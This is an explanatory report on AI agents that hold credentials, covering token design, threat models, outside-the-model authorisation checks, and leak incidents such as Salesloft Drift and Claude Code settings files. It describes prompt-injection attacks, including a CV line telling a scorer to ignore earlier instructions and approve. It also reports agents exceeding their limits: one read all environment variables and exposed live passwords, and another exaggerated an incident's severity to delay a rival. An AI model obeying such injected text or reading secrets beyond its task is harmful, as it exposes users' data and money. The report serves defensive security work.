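# AI agents that hold credentials for remote systems: threats and delegation controls

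## What does it mean for an agent to hold a credential and act for someone?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, a payment service or a company's mail system. Many of these tools run on computers owned by somebody else, and their operators accept a request only if it comes with a credential: a password, key, token or other secret or signed object. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, describe an agent as "a process that holds credentials and takes consequential actions" for a human.

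The agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, then writes a proposed call that names a tool and gives the values to send it. An ordinary program around the model sends the call over the network, usually adding the credential. The program then adds the reply to the text the model uses to choose its next step. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such connections. An agent can also pass part of a job to another agent, called a sub-agent, which may have its own tools and credentials.

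Suppose Ana asks her company's AI travel agent to book one trip for under 500 dollars with an outside booking firm. The agent searches, picks a flight and a hotel, and hands the payment to a payment sub-agent. Ana has stated a goal, but she has not said which pages the agent should read, which fare it should choose, or whether it may send her passport number to the airline. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) treats this as the main difficulty, because two routes to the same goal can touch different resources and disclose different data, and permission for one need not cover the other. A successful booking therefore does not prove that the agent stayed within what Ana allowed.

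Zhou and Zhang also define four terms. Authority is all the resources a party may reach and the effects it may produce, and a permission is one allowed operation within it. A grant passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit consent to one sensitive step or to a wider grant. They distinguish all four from the availability of a tool. For example, the travel agent may have a working "cancel booking" tool without any right to cancel Ana's other trips.

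### Passwords, keys and tokens

Ana could give the travel agent her own password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with sharing a password with any outside application. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gains access to everything in the account, and the owner cannot limit that access to some resources or to a few days. To cut off one application, she must change the password, which cuts off all the others too. A thief who breaks into the application gets whatever the password protects. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft successor to the 2012 standard, adds that people reuse passwords, so a leak at one service can open accounts at unrelated ones.

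An API key is a string that a service issues for programs to use. It lets Ana avoid sharing her password, but anyone who steals a copy can use it from another machine until somebody revokes it, and a static key never expires on its own. In the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), a working group on AI identity wanted the industry to treat API keys as deprecated. The group noted in March 2026 that direct access to most language-model services, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required them.

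OAuth replaces the shared password with a token made for a limited purpose. In Hardt's illustration, a woman lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in only at a server that the site trusts, and that server gives the printing service a token. The standard defines four roles, which map onto Ana's trip as follows:

- The *resource owner* can grant access. This is Ana, whom her company allows to spend from its account with the booking firm.
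- The *client* is the application that makes requests on her behalf, here the travel agent.
- The *authorization server*, or issuer, creates the token. Ana's company runs it.
- The *resource server* holds what the client wants to reach and checks the token first. This is the booking firm's server, the verifier in the example.

The travel agent first sends Ana to the issuer, where she logs in, reviews the access the agent is requesting and approves it. The issuer returns a temporary code, which the agent exchanges for an access token, proving its own identity if it has credentials with the issuer. The agent then presents the token to the booking firm with each request and never handles Ana's password. The OAuth specification largely doesn't cover how the booking firm comes to trust a token from another company's issuer.

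The issuer can apply its policies once, when it creates the token. After that, as Hardt and colleagues explain, the resource server only has to validate the token. This works less well for agents because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority. The issuer has to decide what to allow before anyone knows exactly which operations the agent will perform, so it must either grant more than the task turns out to need or have the agent come back for another token.

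Access tokens are commonly bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the part of the standard that deals with them, define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same way as any other holder, without showing possession of a cryptographic key. In a web request it normally travels in a header line called "Authorization", after the word "Bearer". Anyone who copies that line can send it from elsewhere and get the same access until the token expires. Jones and Hardt advise against placing the token in a web address, where it is likely to end up in a log. (A key-bound token works only alongside proof that the sender holds a particular private key.)

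A refresh token is more useful to a thief than a single access token. The client presents it only to the issuer, in exchange for new access tokens of the same or narrower scope. Someone who steals it may be able to keep obtaining access after the original access token has expired, until the refresh token expires or the issuer revokes it. If the issuer has also given the client separate credentials, the thief needs those too.

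The owner of a private key never sends it. The owner signs a message with the key, and the other side checks the signature with a matching public key. A break-in at the issuer therefore exposes nothing that an attacker could use to sign in the client's name, which is one reason Hardt and colleagues recommend this method for clients. But a thief who copies the private key from the agent's machine can produce new signatures until the owner replaces the key.

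### What is in a token

Some tokens are random strings that the verifier looks up with the issuer. Others carry their contents with them. The usual format for the second sort is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, define as a set of named fields that the issuer can sign. A signature stops others from altering the fields. It does not hide them, and anyone who holds a token that is signed but not encrypted can read it. The scope field comes from a later standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. A token for Ana's trip might contain:

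| Field | Meaning | Value for Ana's trip |
|---|---|---|
| iss | the issuer | ana-company-issuer |
| sub | the subject, whom the token is about | ana |
| aud | the audience, meaning the intended recipients | booking-firm |
| scope | the permitted actions and limits | book-one-trip max-500-usd |
| jti | an identifier unique to this token | 7f3a91c2 |
| iat | time of issue | 1796115600 |
| nbf | "not before", the start time | 1796115600 |
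| exp | expiry time | 1796116200 |

The times are in seconds since the start of 1970, so this token is valid for ten minutes from 09:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. The verifier must refuse it before the start time and from the expiry time onward. The standard permits some leeway, usually no more than a few minutes, for clocks that disagree. If the token has an audience field and the recipient is not in it, the recipient must reject the token. This prevents a dishonest hotel from taking a token meant for itself and using it at the booking firm. The unique identifier helps against replay, which means presenting a captured token again, but only if the verifier stores the identifiers it has accepted.

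All seven fields that come from the JWT standard are optional. Jones, Bradley and Sakimura leave each application to decide which ones it requires, so knowing that a system uses signed JWTs reveals little about how tightly it limits them. OAuth defines no scope values of its own, so "max-500-usd" caps Ana's spending only if the booking firm's software recognises the phrase and compares it with the price.

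### Identity, permission and acting for another

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. The booking firm can be certain that a request comes from Ana's travel agent and still have good reason to refuse a 900-dollar hotel. A bearer token can also show that somebody granted access without showing who is now using it. Hardt and colleagues state that OAuth is an authorisation protocol and does not authenticate users. Developers add a layer such as OpenID Connect to do that. Some developers use an access token to look up a user's identifier and treat the result as proof of who is present, a common practice that the standard does not cover.

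Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can identify itself when it acts for Ana. In impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies Ana, and the booking firm cannot tell the agent from her. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows both parties. Under their standard, Ana remains the subject of the delegation token, and an "act" field identifies the travel agent. When the travel agent passes the payment on, the issuer can create a new token with the payment sub-agent as the current actor and the travel agent nested inside as an earlier one.

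Under the standard, a verifier must base its decision only on the main fields and the current actor, and must treat the earlier actors nested in "act" as information only. A booking firm that follows this rule cannot refuse a payment because it distrusts the travel agent in the middle of the chain. "Act" also does not narrow the scope of authority at each handover. This narrowing, called attenuation, needs separate rules.

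When an agent uses a person's login, even these distinctions are lost. The OpenID Foundation group called credential sharing between people and agents the most pressing threat in the field, ahead of any novel technical exploit. Its members reported private equity firms whose AI assistants searched email and document stores under the partners' logins while preparing mergers, and insurers whose agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs record every action under the human's name, so an investigator cannot tell which of the two was responsible. These practitioners described their own industries and gave no counts, so their reports show that the practice exists in sensitive settings but not how common it is.

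### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm with credentials that nobody has stolen. The standard example is in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

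Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the new permission. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare then added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

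Security researchers call the underlying condition *ambient authority*. A program has ambient authority when it can request an operation just by naming it and the object, and the system checks only whether the program has general permission to do it. Hardy's answer was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability to write to it, and so could not give the compiler one.

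*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents. Scoped delegation has limits, such as on resources, operations and time. Unscoped delegation amounts to ambient authority, which an agent can reuse across tasks. If Ana's company gives the travel agent a standing token for its whole account with the booking firm, the agent is in the same position as the compiler, because the token works for any booking reference in a request, no matter who supplied it.

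### Prompt injection

The compiler followed fixed code, but an agent decides what to do next from text, and some of that text comes from strangers. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in something the agent reads so that the model follows it as instructions. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something it will process. For Ana, the equivalent is a hotel description with a hidden instruction to book a more expensive room.

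Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers largely fixed by making the database treat user input strictly as data. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this fix does not work for language models. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Marking outside content as data, or training models to give it less weight, makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what it can do with its tools. His argument is based on how the models work, not on measured attack rates, but it identifies a gap in Hardy's remedy. Capabilities protected the compiler because its programmers could specify which one to use for which file. If the travel agent holds one capability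 for Ana's trip and another for a colleague's, injected text may cause the model to pick the wrong one, although the agent still cannot reach anything for which it holds no capability.

Zhou and Zhang address the same problem by distinguishing influence from authority. The hotel's page may properly supply a price that changes the agent's choice, but it has no authority to raise Ana's limit. A check outside the model has to enforce that distinction.

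### Stating a threat model

Whether a control is good enough depends on what it has to withstand. A threat model lists the assets to protect, the attackers and their abilities, the parts of the system that the designer trusts, and the security goals that should hold under those assumptions. For Ana's trip, the assets include the company's money, her passport details and the agents' credentials. The attackers might be someone who wrote a web page that the travel agent reads, a thief with a copied token, or someone who has taken over the payment sub-agent. Dantuluri and Sundi trust the issuer and the verifiers but not any agent's model, and they assume that an attacker may control everything the model writes. The goals for Ana are that the agents buy at most one trip, for less than 500 dollars, and that the payment can be traced to her approval. An unexpired bearer token can meet the spending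 goals if nobody can copy it and the booking firm enforces the limits, but if a thief does copy it, the firm cannot tell the thief's request from the agent's.

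## Who is the attacker, and what is assumed to be safe?

Most threat models published for agents in 2026 start from prompt injection, but they differ on what else an attacker can do, such as stealing tokens, taking over a sub-agent or falsifying the records. Some designs aim to stop a bad action, while others aim only to leave evidence of who authorised it.

### Attackers and goals

Dantuluri and Sundi describe four adversaries. Applied to Ana's trip, they are:

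- *Confused deputy.* Text on a hotel's page causes the travel agent to use authority it really has for the attacker's purpose.
- *Token theft and replay.* Someone copies a token from an agent or a tool and sends it from elsewhere.
- *Privilege escalation by prompt injection.* Injected text causes the agent to request a wider scope, or to call a tool that the trip does not need.
- *Compromised sub-agent.* An attacker takes over the payment sub-agent, which holds more authority than one payment requires.

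The attacker can control what the models write, watch and replay network traffic, and take credentials from a compromised agent or tool, but cannot break the cryptography. Dantuluri and Sundi trust the issuer and the verifiers, and assume that a verifier can reliably tell which running program is calling it.

Under these assumptions, the delegation controls have five goals. A hijacked agent should not be able to use more authority than someone explicitly delegated to it. Each handover should only ever narrow that authority. A credential stolen from one program should not work anywhere else. Operators should be able to revoke a compromised agent's authority promptly, and to trace every privileged action to a chain of delegation.

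These goals do not fully cover the first adversary, because a confused deputy already has permission for what it does. If injected text leads the travel agent to book the attacker's own hotel for 480 dollars, the agent stays within Ana's limit and all five goals still hold. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker blocked the confused-deputy attack they tried on it, but it would have allowed this booking because it checks only signatures, revocation, the sender and the token's limits.

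Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, considers a wider range of attackers. The Agent Identity Protocol uses tokens to which each agent adds signed, narrower limits before passing them on. Its seven adversaries are:

- a sub-agent that tries to widen its authority
- someone who takes over the web domain where an agent publishes its public key
- a thief who replays a token
- a verifier that skips its checks
- an agent that files a false report of its results
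- sub-agents that collude
- someone who sends a token with rules so complicated that evaluating them ties up the verifier

The protocol blocks attempts to widen authority. Expiry times stop late replays, and caps on rule evaluation reduce the risk of overload. The protocol does not prevent false reports or collusion and at most makes them traceable afterwards, because signatures show who filed a report and which agents handed work to each other. Prakash assumes that verifiers are honest and correct, because one that skips its checks can accept anything.

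Prakash also considers a hijacked domain detectable because the agent signs the document containing its public key. This signature helps only a verifier that already has the genuine key. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the domain could publish a document with a new public key and sign it with the matching private key.

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which produces a signed record as evidence of what a person authorised and which agents then passed the task on. The attacker can inject text into what an agent reads, read tokens in transit, replay them in another session, forge or alter them, and insert false entries into the chain. The paper excludes attackers who hold the issuer's private key, can break the cryptography, or can tamper with the channel on which the issuer and the agents agree a session identifier. The first exclusion is a large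 one because, in the protocol's first version, the issuer's key signs every entry, including those that describe what the agents did. A thief with that key could therefore invent both Ana's approval and everything that supposedly followed from it.

In *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026) offer a different way to prove a person's involvement. They combine a user's face data with the agent's identifier and scope in one token. An identity provider can recover the identifier and scope only if the face captured at approval is close enough to the one on file. Their threat model covers three attacks. In tampering, the attacker alters the token in transit to change its scope or break the link between user and agent. In identity spoofing, the attacker invents a user or agent identity so that a false token appears to come from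 someone trusted. In instance spoofing, the attacker applies a genuine token to a different agent or user.

All three threats concern whether the approval is genuine, so none covers the travel agent reading a malicious page while it holds a valid token. The design is also exposed earlier, when the agent interprets the task and works out which privileges it needs, before the user approves the result. Injected text could lead the agent to request too much, and if Ana did not notice, her face would be bound to the excessive request. Benjamin and colleagues leave a rigorous security analysis to future work.

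### What each design trusts

Two other designs from August 2026 assume a stronger attacker. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) lets the adversary fully take over one party, which may be a sub-agent, a tool server or the agent that assigns the subtasks. The adversary can find the limits by watching which requests succeed, and can keep this influence for a whole session. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) lets the attacker control the main agent and all its sub-agents at once, steal or replay tokens, crash processes and alter ordinary audit storage, but it assumes that the machine running its own checks is safe.

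| Design | Model | Host machine | Issuer and verifiers | Keys | Log | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dantuluri and Sundi | Untrusted | No separate assumption | Trusted | Infrastructure's keys trusted | Part of the trusted infrastructure | Broken cryptography, compromised infrastructure |
| Prakash | Agents may be malicious | No separate assumption | Verifiers trusted | Agents' private keys trusted | Agents report their own results, perhaps falsely | Misuse or collusion within scope, replay before expiry, stolen private keys |
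| Dalugoda | Exposed to injected text | No separate assumption | Trusted | Issuer's key trusted | Signed chain, but summaries may mislead | Stolen issuer key, insecure session set-up, enforcement of scope |
| Benjamin and colleagues | Agents may be rogue, yet they propose the scope | No separate assumption | Identity provider and token service trusted | Both services' keys trusted | Kept by the same two services | How agents work out the scope |
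| Muruaga | Untrusted | One compromised party at a time | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Attacks spread over several sessions, wrong values in a permitted call |
| Tong and colleagues | Untrusted | Trusted where the checks run | Trusted | User's signing key trusted | Ordinary storage untrusted | Compromised hosts, routes around the check, poor policies |

The first four designs make no separate assumption about the machine that runs the agent, although that machine usually stores the agent's credentials. The log column also does not show a disagreement about whether logs can be trusted. Muruaga treats the audit store as part of the trusted system and refuses any action when the store is unreachable. Tong and colleagues expect someone to tamper with ordinary logs, so they require that missing evidence count as incomplete and never as proof that nothing happened.

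### The same attack under different assumptions

Ana's token is valid from 09:00 to 09:10. Suppose a thief copies it at 09:03 and sends it from another machine at 09:05, asking for a trip that costs 450 dollars. Dantuluri and Sundi treat this as a central case, and their third goal requires the request to fail. Prakash puts it out of scope. The token has not expired and the request is within the token's limits, so it passes the protocol's own checks, and Prakash leaves stopping the thief to encrypted connections and one-time values. Under Dalugoda's rules, the stolen record fails in a new session but remains usable in the original one until it expires, by default after 24 hours.

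Even the strictest of these answers depends on an assumption. When Dantuluri and Sundi let the attacker present the victim's workload identity along with the stolen token, the token worked. They reasonably report this as a stated assumption rather than a flaw, so their threat model does not cover a thief who can use the travel agent's identity key.

The designs divide differently over redirected payments. A web page might tell the travel agent to send the deposit to the attacker's account. The agent is allowed to make payments, and the amount is under the limit. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) covers this case by recording where each sensitive value came from and rejecting a payment whose recipient appears only in untrusted content. Muruaga leaves it to other mechanisms to check a call's values in detail.

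The rule is easy to apply when the user names the recipient, but Ana has asked the agent to find a hotel, so even the honest hotel's details come only from pages the agent reads. Her company would have to declare some source trustworthy, perhaps the booking firm's directory. Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their system cannot make up for trust in the wrong source.

### Moving the decision out of the model

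Dantuluri and Sundi call their standard the untrusted-model property. A system meets it only if, even when an attacker fully controls the agent's output, the agent cannot exceed its delegated authority or use a stolen credential elsewhere, and it leaves a record that investigators can attribute. They conclude that the model cannot be the part that decides on access, because a hijacked model would grant it.

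*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reaches the same design without assuming that the model is hostile. It treats language models as "unreliable authorization subjects" and their output as one input to the authorisation decision. It excludes tampering with a model's weights or training, except where that directly affects authorisation at run time. Whether the model is hostile or merely unreliable hardly matters to an outside check, which compares a proposed call with a grant regardless of why the model proposed it.

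In Ana's case, the payment sub-agent's model might write a call to pay 900 dollars. A program outside the model receives the call, finds the signed grant, and checks the agent, action, amount and expiry time against it. It refuses the call because the grant allows only 500 dollars. If the company had written "never spend more than 500 dollars" in the agent's instructions, the model would read that sentence in the same input as any injected text, and could follow the injected text instead. Muruaga makes the same point about the common instruction to ask before deleting anything, which a model can ignore.

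Experiments support the premise that models sometimes comply with injected text. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 45 tasks containing injected instructions. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 tasks and the other in 44. The outside monitor blocked all of these actions, as expected, because each needed a permission that the grant lacked or that someone had revoked. Stronger models resist much better. Muruaga cites a contest with 272,000 attacks in which success rates against 13 leading models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. But no model resisted every attack, and an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success.

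Muruaga also tested enforcement with the model unable to resist the attack, by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The test covered 609 pairings of a user's task with an attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Attacks that sent data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the checks, depending on the setting, and in none with them. The success rate of attacks that altered records fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. In a separate run with a working model, the checks reduced the share of users' tasks completed under attack by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve held actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

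Enforcing limits outside the model gives less protection if a model still sets them. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that choose a token's scope by how closely permissions match the meaning of the task, and this choice may depend on a model. Later agents cannot widen the scope, but it may have been too wide from the start. The biometric design has a similar weakness, except that a person sees the scope first.

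### What a check outside the model cannot prevent

The 480-dollar booking at the attacker's hotel passes every check because Ana authorised a booking of that kind. The checks limit what authority an agent can use and in what combinations, but they don't ensure that a permitted action is the right one. Muruaga calls this limit the alignment boundary. On InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 injection cases, rules against dangerous combinations such as reading private data and then sending a message outside stopped all 544 data-theft cases. But of the 510 cases where the attacker sought direct harm, 60.4% still succeeded, because a single permitted action was enough.

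An agent can also leak data through a channel it is allowed to use. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check can prevent this if it ignores the content and volume of what the agent sends. Suppose the travel agent may message the hotel, and the check examines the sender, purpose, operation, declared data type and destination. If the check allows a message about a late arrival, it must also allow one that matches it on all five but includes a colleague's passport number in the text. The proof applies to any permitted destination that an attacker can read.

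They tested this with 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the granted authority. Three succeeded, all in a code-review task whose legitimate output was a public comment. A monitor that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks. It could not distinguish a proper disclosure from a leak, which a monitor must do to prevent leaks without blocking legitimate work.

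Errors in the policy also let attacks succeed. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one external destination to the grants, as an administrator might for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded even though the monitor was unchanged. When Muruaga removed one forbidden combination from the InjecAgent rules, data theft rose from zero to 39.9%.

A check can stop only the calls that reach it. Tong and colleagues therefore require whoever runs the system to list every credential, network address and process that could produce a protected effect, and to route them all through the check. Their prototype confirms that the system matches the list but does not search for anything missing from it. If the travel agent can also read an old API key for the booking firm from a file, it can bypass the check, and their guarantee no longer applies.

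Harm does not always need an attacker. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) simulated a queue of security incidents and blocked agents from interfering with incidents assigned to others. An agent could still delay another's work by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which it had permission to do, and neither of the two defences in the experiment detected this.

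## What has happened when agents' credentials leaked or were misused?

In the best-documented theft of an agent's credentials so far, the attackers took the tokens without targeting the model. In other cases, a coding assistant exposed its user's secrets, or attackers used agents to find and exploit secrets that other people had left in public.

Incident reports can establish that an attack route was open and how far someone got, but not how often such attacks happen, because nobody knows how many similar systems escaped or how many thefts went unnoticed. They also rarely settle whether a particular control would have worked, since the attacker might have found a way around it. Many of the published figures come from companies that sell tools for finding or replacing leaked credentials, and these companies have a commercial reason to publish large numbers.

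### Tokens stolen from a chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent made by the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses put it on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Each of these businesses granted Drift OAuth tokens for its own Salesforce account, so a break-in at Salesloft could expose hundreds of other organisations.

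Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the attack, dates the data thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. If the intruders took the tokens between March and June, the tokens remained usable for at least five weeks before their first known use. The attacker exported large volumes of data from many companies' accounts and then searched it for further credentials, including passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud. Google's researchers judged that collecting credentials was the main purpose.

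Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations "potentially impacted" by the Salesloft Drift breach. The usual figure of 700 therefore counts possible victims, not confirmed thefts. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* names the security companies Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium among the confirmed victims.

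Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure, published a detailed account of how it was affected. It had used Drift on its website, and the stolen credential gave access to the Salesforce account where it kept customers' support cases.

| Date in 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 August | The attacker tests a Cloudflare API token of unknown origin, which turns out to be invalid |
| 12 August, 22:14 | The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with Drift's credential |
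| 13 to 16 August | The attacker explores the account and counts the records |
| 17 August, 11:11 | The attacker starts a bulk export of the text of support cases, which takes just over three minutes |
| 17 August, 11:15 | The attacker deletes the export job to hide it |
| 20 August | Salesloft, working with Salesforce, revokes Drift's access and refresh tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
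| 25 August | Cloudflare disables Drift's user account and revokes its client ID and secrets |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies the affected customers |

Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the export from the remaining logs. Customers sometimes paste keys into support requests, and the staff found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text. They replaced all of the tokens, and saw no suspicious use of them and no break-in to Cloudflare's own services.

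The revocation on 20 August came too late for Cloudflare, because the attacker had finished three days earlier. Cloudflare didn't hear about the compromise for another three days after the revocation. Okta, which sells identity software, blames that delay on the lack of a shared way for organisations to signal that a credential is compromised. But Salesloft and Salesforce could cut off the Salesforce connections for every customer at once, and most of the delay before they did so was in noticing the theft.

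Okta's complaint fits Drift's email connection better. On 9 August, the attacker used that connection's tokens to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google accounts. Google confirmed this only on 28 August and then revoked those tokens separately. Salesloft had earlier indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected.

The attacker sent requests straight to Salesforce from other machines, without using Drift's model. The same theft could have happened to a connection with no AI in it. This was the token theft and replay described in the threat models, and its scale depended on how many customers had trusted one supplier.

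Cloudflare now recommends restricting such connections to known network addresses and binding sessions. An address restriction would have blocked the logins Cloudflare recorded, but the intruders had been inside Salesloft's systems and might have been able to send their requests from there. With a narrower token that had no permission to read support cases, they could not have exported them, although Drift might then have lost some function Cloudflare wanted.

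Pellera's *Threat Intel Report 2026 May* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which attackers used a stolen OAuth token to access internal systems at Vercel, a web-hosting company. The token belonged to an AI productivity tool that somebody had authorised in Vercel's Google account. In February 2026, malware infected the computer of an employee at one of Vercel's vendors. Nobody had revoked the token, and by April the attackers had had access for two months. Resetting passwords and requiring a second login factor had no effect. An OAuth token is separate from the password, so changing the password does not necessarily cut off the application.

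The clearest Salesforce example of prompt injection is ForcedLeak, a flaw in the company's agent product, Agentforce, that is not known to have been used in a theft. According to Okta, instructions hidden in a customer record could have led an agent to send data to an outside address. Salesforce responded by limiting the addresses to which its agents can send output. The scarcity of public reports of such thefts is only weak evidence that they are rare. An agent that follows injected instructions uses its normal credentials from its normal machine, so its requests look routine in a log.

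### Coding assistants that expose secrets

A coding assistant, an agent that reads and writes software on a developer's computer, often needs real credentials to test the software against a database or an outside service. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported that one assistant, Anthropic's Claude Code, had been saving some of these credentials in files that developers then published by accident.

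Claude Code asks developers before it runs a command, and one possible answer is "Yes, and don't ask again". Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that developers gave this answer for commands that contained passwords and API keys. Claude Code saved the approvals, including the secrets, in a settings file within the project. The secrets leaked when some developers uploaded the whole project, including this file, to GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

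Apiiro collected the data by examining public projects, but press accounts of its totals disagree. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 2,282 secrets, of which 1,122 were in local settings files and 1,160 were in shared settings, older versions of files and saved conversations with agents. Slashdot instead gives 1,122 as the number of public copies of the local settings file. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, counts 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 projects, including database passwords and keys for logging in to remote machines. The accounts agree on the cause and on the rough scale of a couple of thousand secrets.

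No attacker had to deceive the assistant here, and each developer had approved the command. The approval was meant to let the command run again, but it also wrote a credential to disk, which the developer may not have realised. A log of approvals can be a useful control, but one that records the full text of commands gives attackers another place to steal credentials from.

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports another case from the same month. During a routine code review, an assistant could not find its configuration file and read all the computer's environment variables, which are named settings that the operating system passes to programs and often include keys. The assistant exposed live passwords and tokens for a personnel system, and it repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. The headline calls the assistant's description of this a confession. A model's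 account of its own behaviour is weaker evidence than a record of the files it opened, because the account can be plausible but wrong.

In some tests, a "leak" means only that an agent sent a secret to its model provider. Kevin Roleke placed realistic but fake secrets in six software projects and ran coding agents on them in isolated environments. A program between each agent and its model provider recorded every outgoing message. When asked to look around the code and help with set-up, every agent sent the provider at least one secret from each project on every run. The secrets did not appear in public. For one project, agents sent only one secret on average, although several were available.

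Roleke's prompt gave the agents a strong reason to open configuration files, so the result does not give a rate for ordinary work. It does show that a secret can leave the machine without any attack and without the agent using it. Once an agent has read a file, the program sends the file's contents to the model, so the secret's safety also depends on the provider's security and data retention.

### Agents that use other people's exposed secrets

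Attackers also run their own agents. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a free security-testing framework, to search GitHub for the secrets that OAuth applications use to identify themselves. An ARTEX user states a goal in ordinary language, and a language model plans the steps and runs the tools.

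In the arrangement Microsoft describes, an application can sign in as itself, with no person present. Anyone who holds the application's secret can therefore obtain new tokens until the owner replaces the secret. Short-lived access tokens give little protection if that secret is public and never expires.

*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that from 28 October onward, Microsoft's researchers saw sign-ins, all from one network address, with exposed credentials that were still valid. In one case the attackers made heavy use of the victim's AI services and took data from storage accounts and from Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing passwords and keys. As with Drift, the first credential gave the attackers access to a store of others.

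During the intrusion, the agent began taking data from Key Vault five minutes after it started its search, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). When a technical error caused one batch of requests to fail, the agent corrected it and succeeded about 28 seconds later without human help. GitGuardian, which sells detection of leaked secrets, sponsored the article and employs its author.

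He concludes that the time between a leak and its first abuse has shrunk, but the five minutes run from the start of the search, not from the leak. The secret may already have been public for months by then, and deleting or replacing it at any point in that period would have stopped this sign-in. Still, the case shows that once an attacker has started looking, a defender who waits for an alert and then calls a meeting will probably be too late.

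The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. According to the summary in Reed (2026), *SecBlog Weekly 012*, the FBI found that various attackers had used the tool since at least August, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX has no model of its own and sends its requests to commercial or freely available models, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. Its developer withdrew the original on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies remained. The FBI cited a count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet in early November. This count measures installations, some of which may have belonged to legitimate testers.

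Attackers can find secrets without a specialised tool. Only four of the roughly 45 agent-based attack frameworks in GitGuardian's catalogue, counting variants, connect a dedicated secret scanner to the agent. The others rely on general abilities such as running commands and reading web pages. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, also included the use of publicly exposed third-party credentials.

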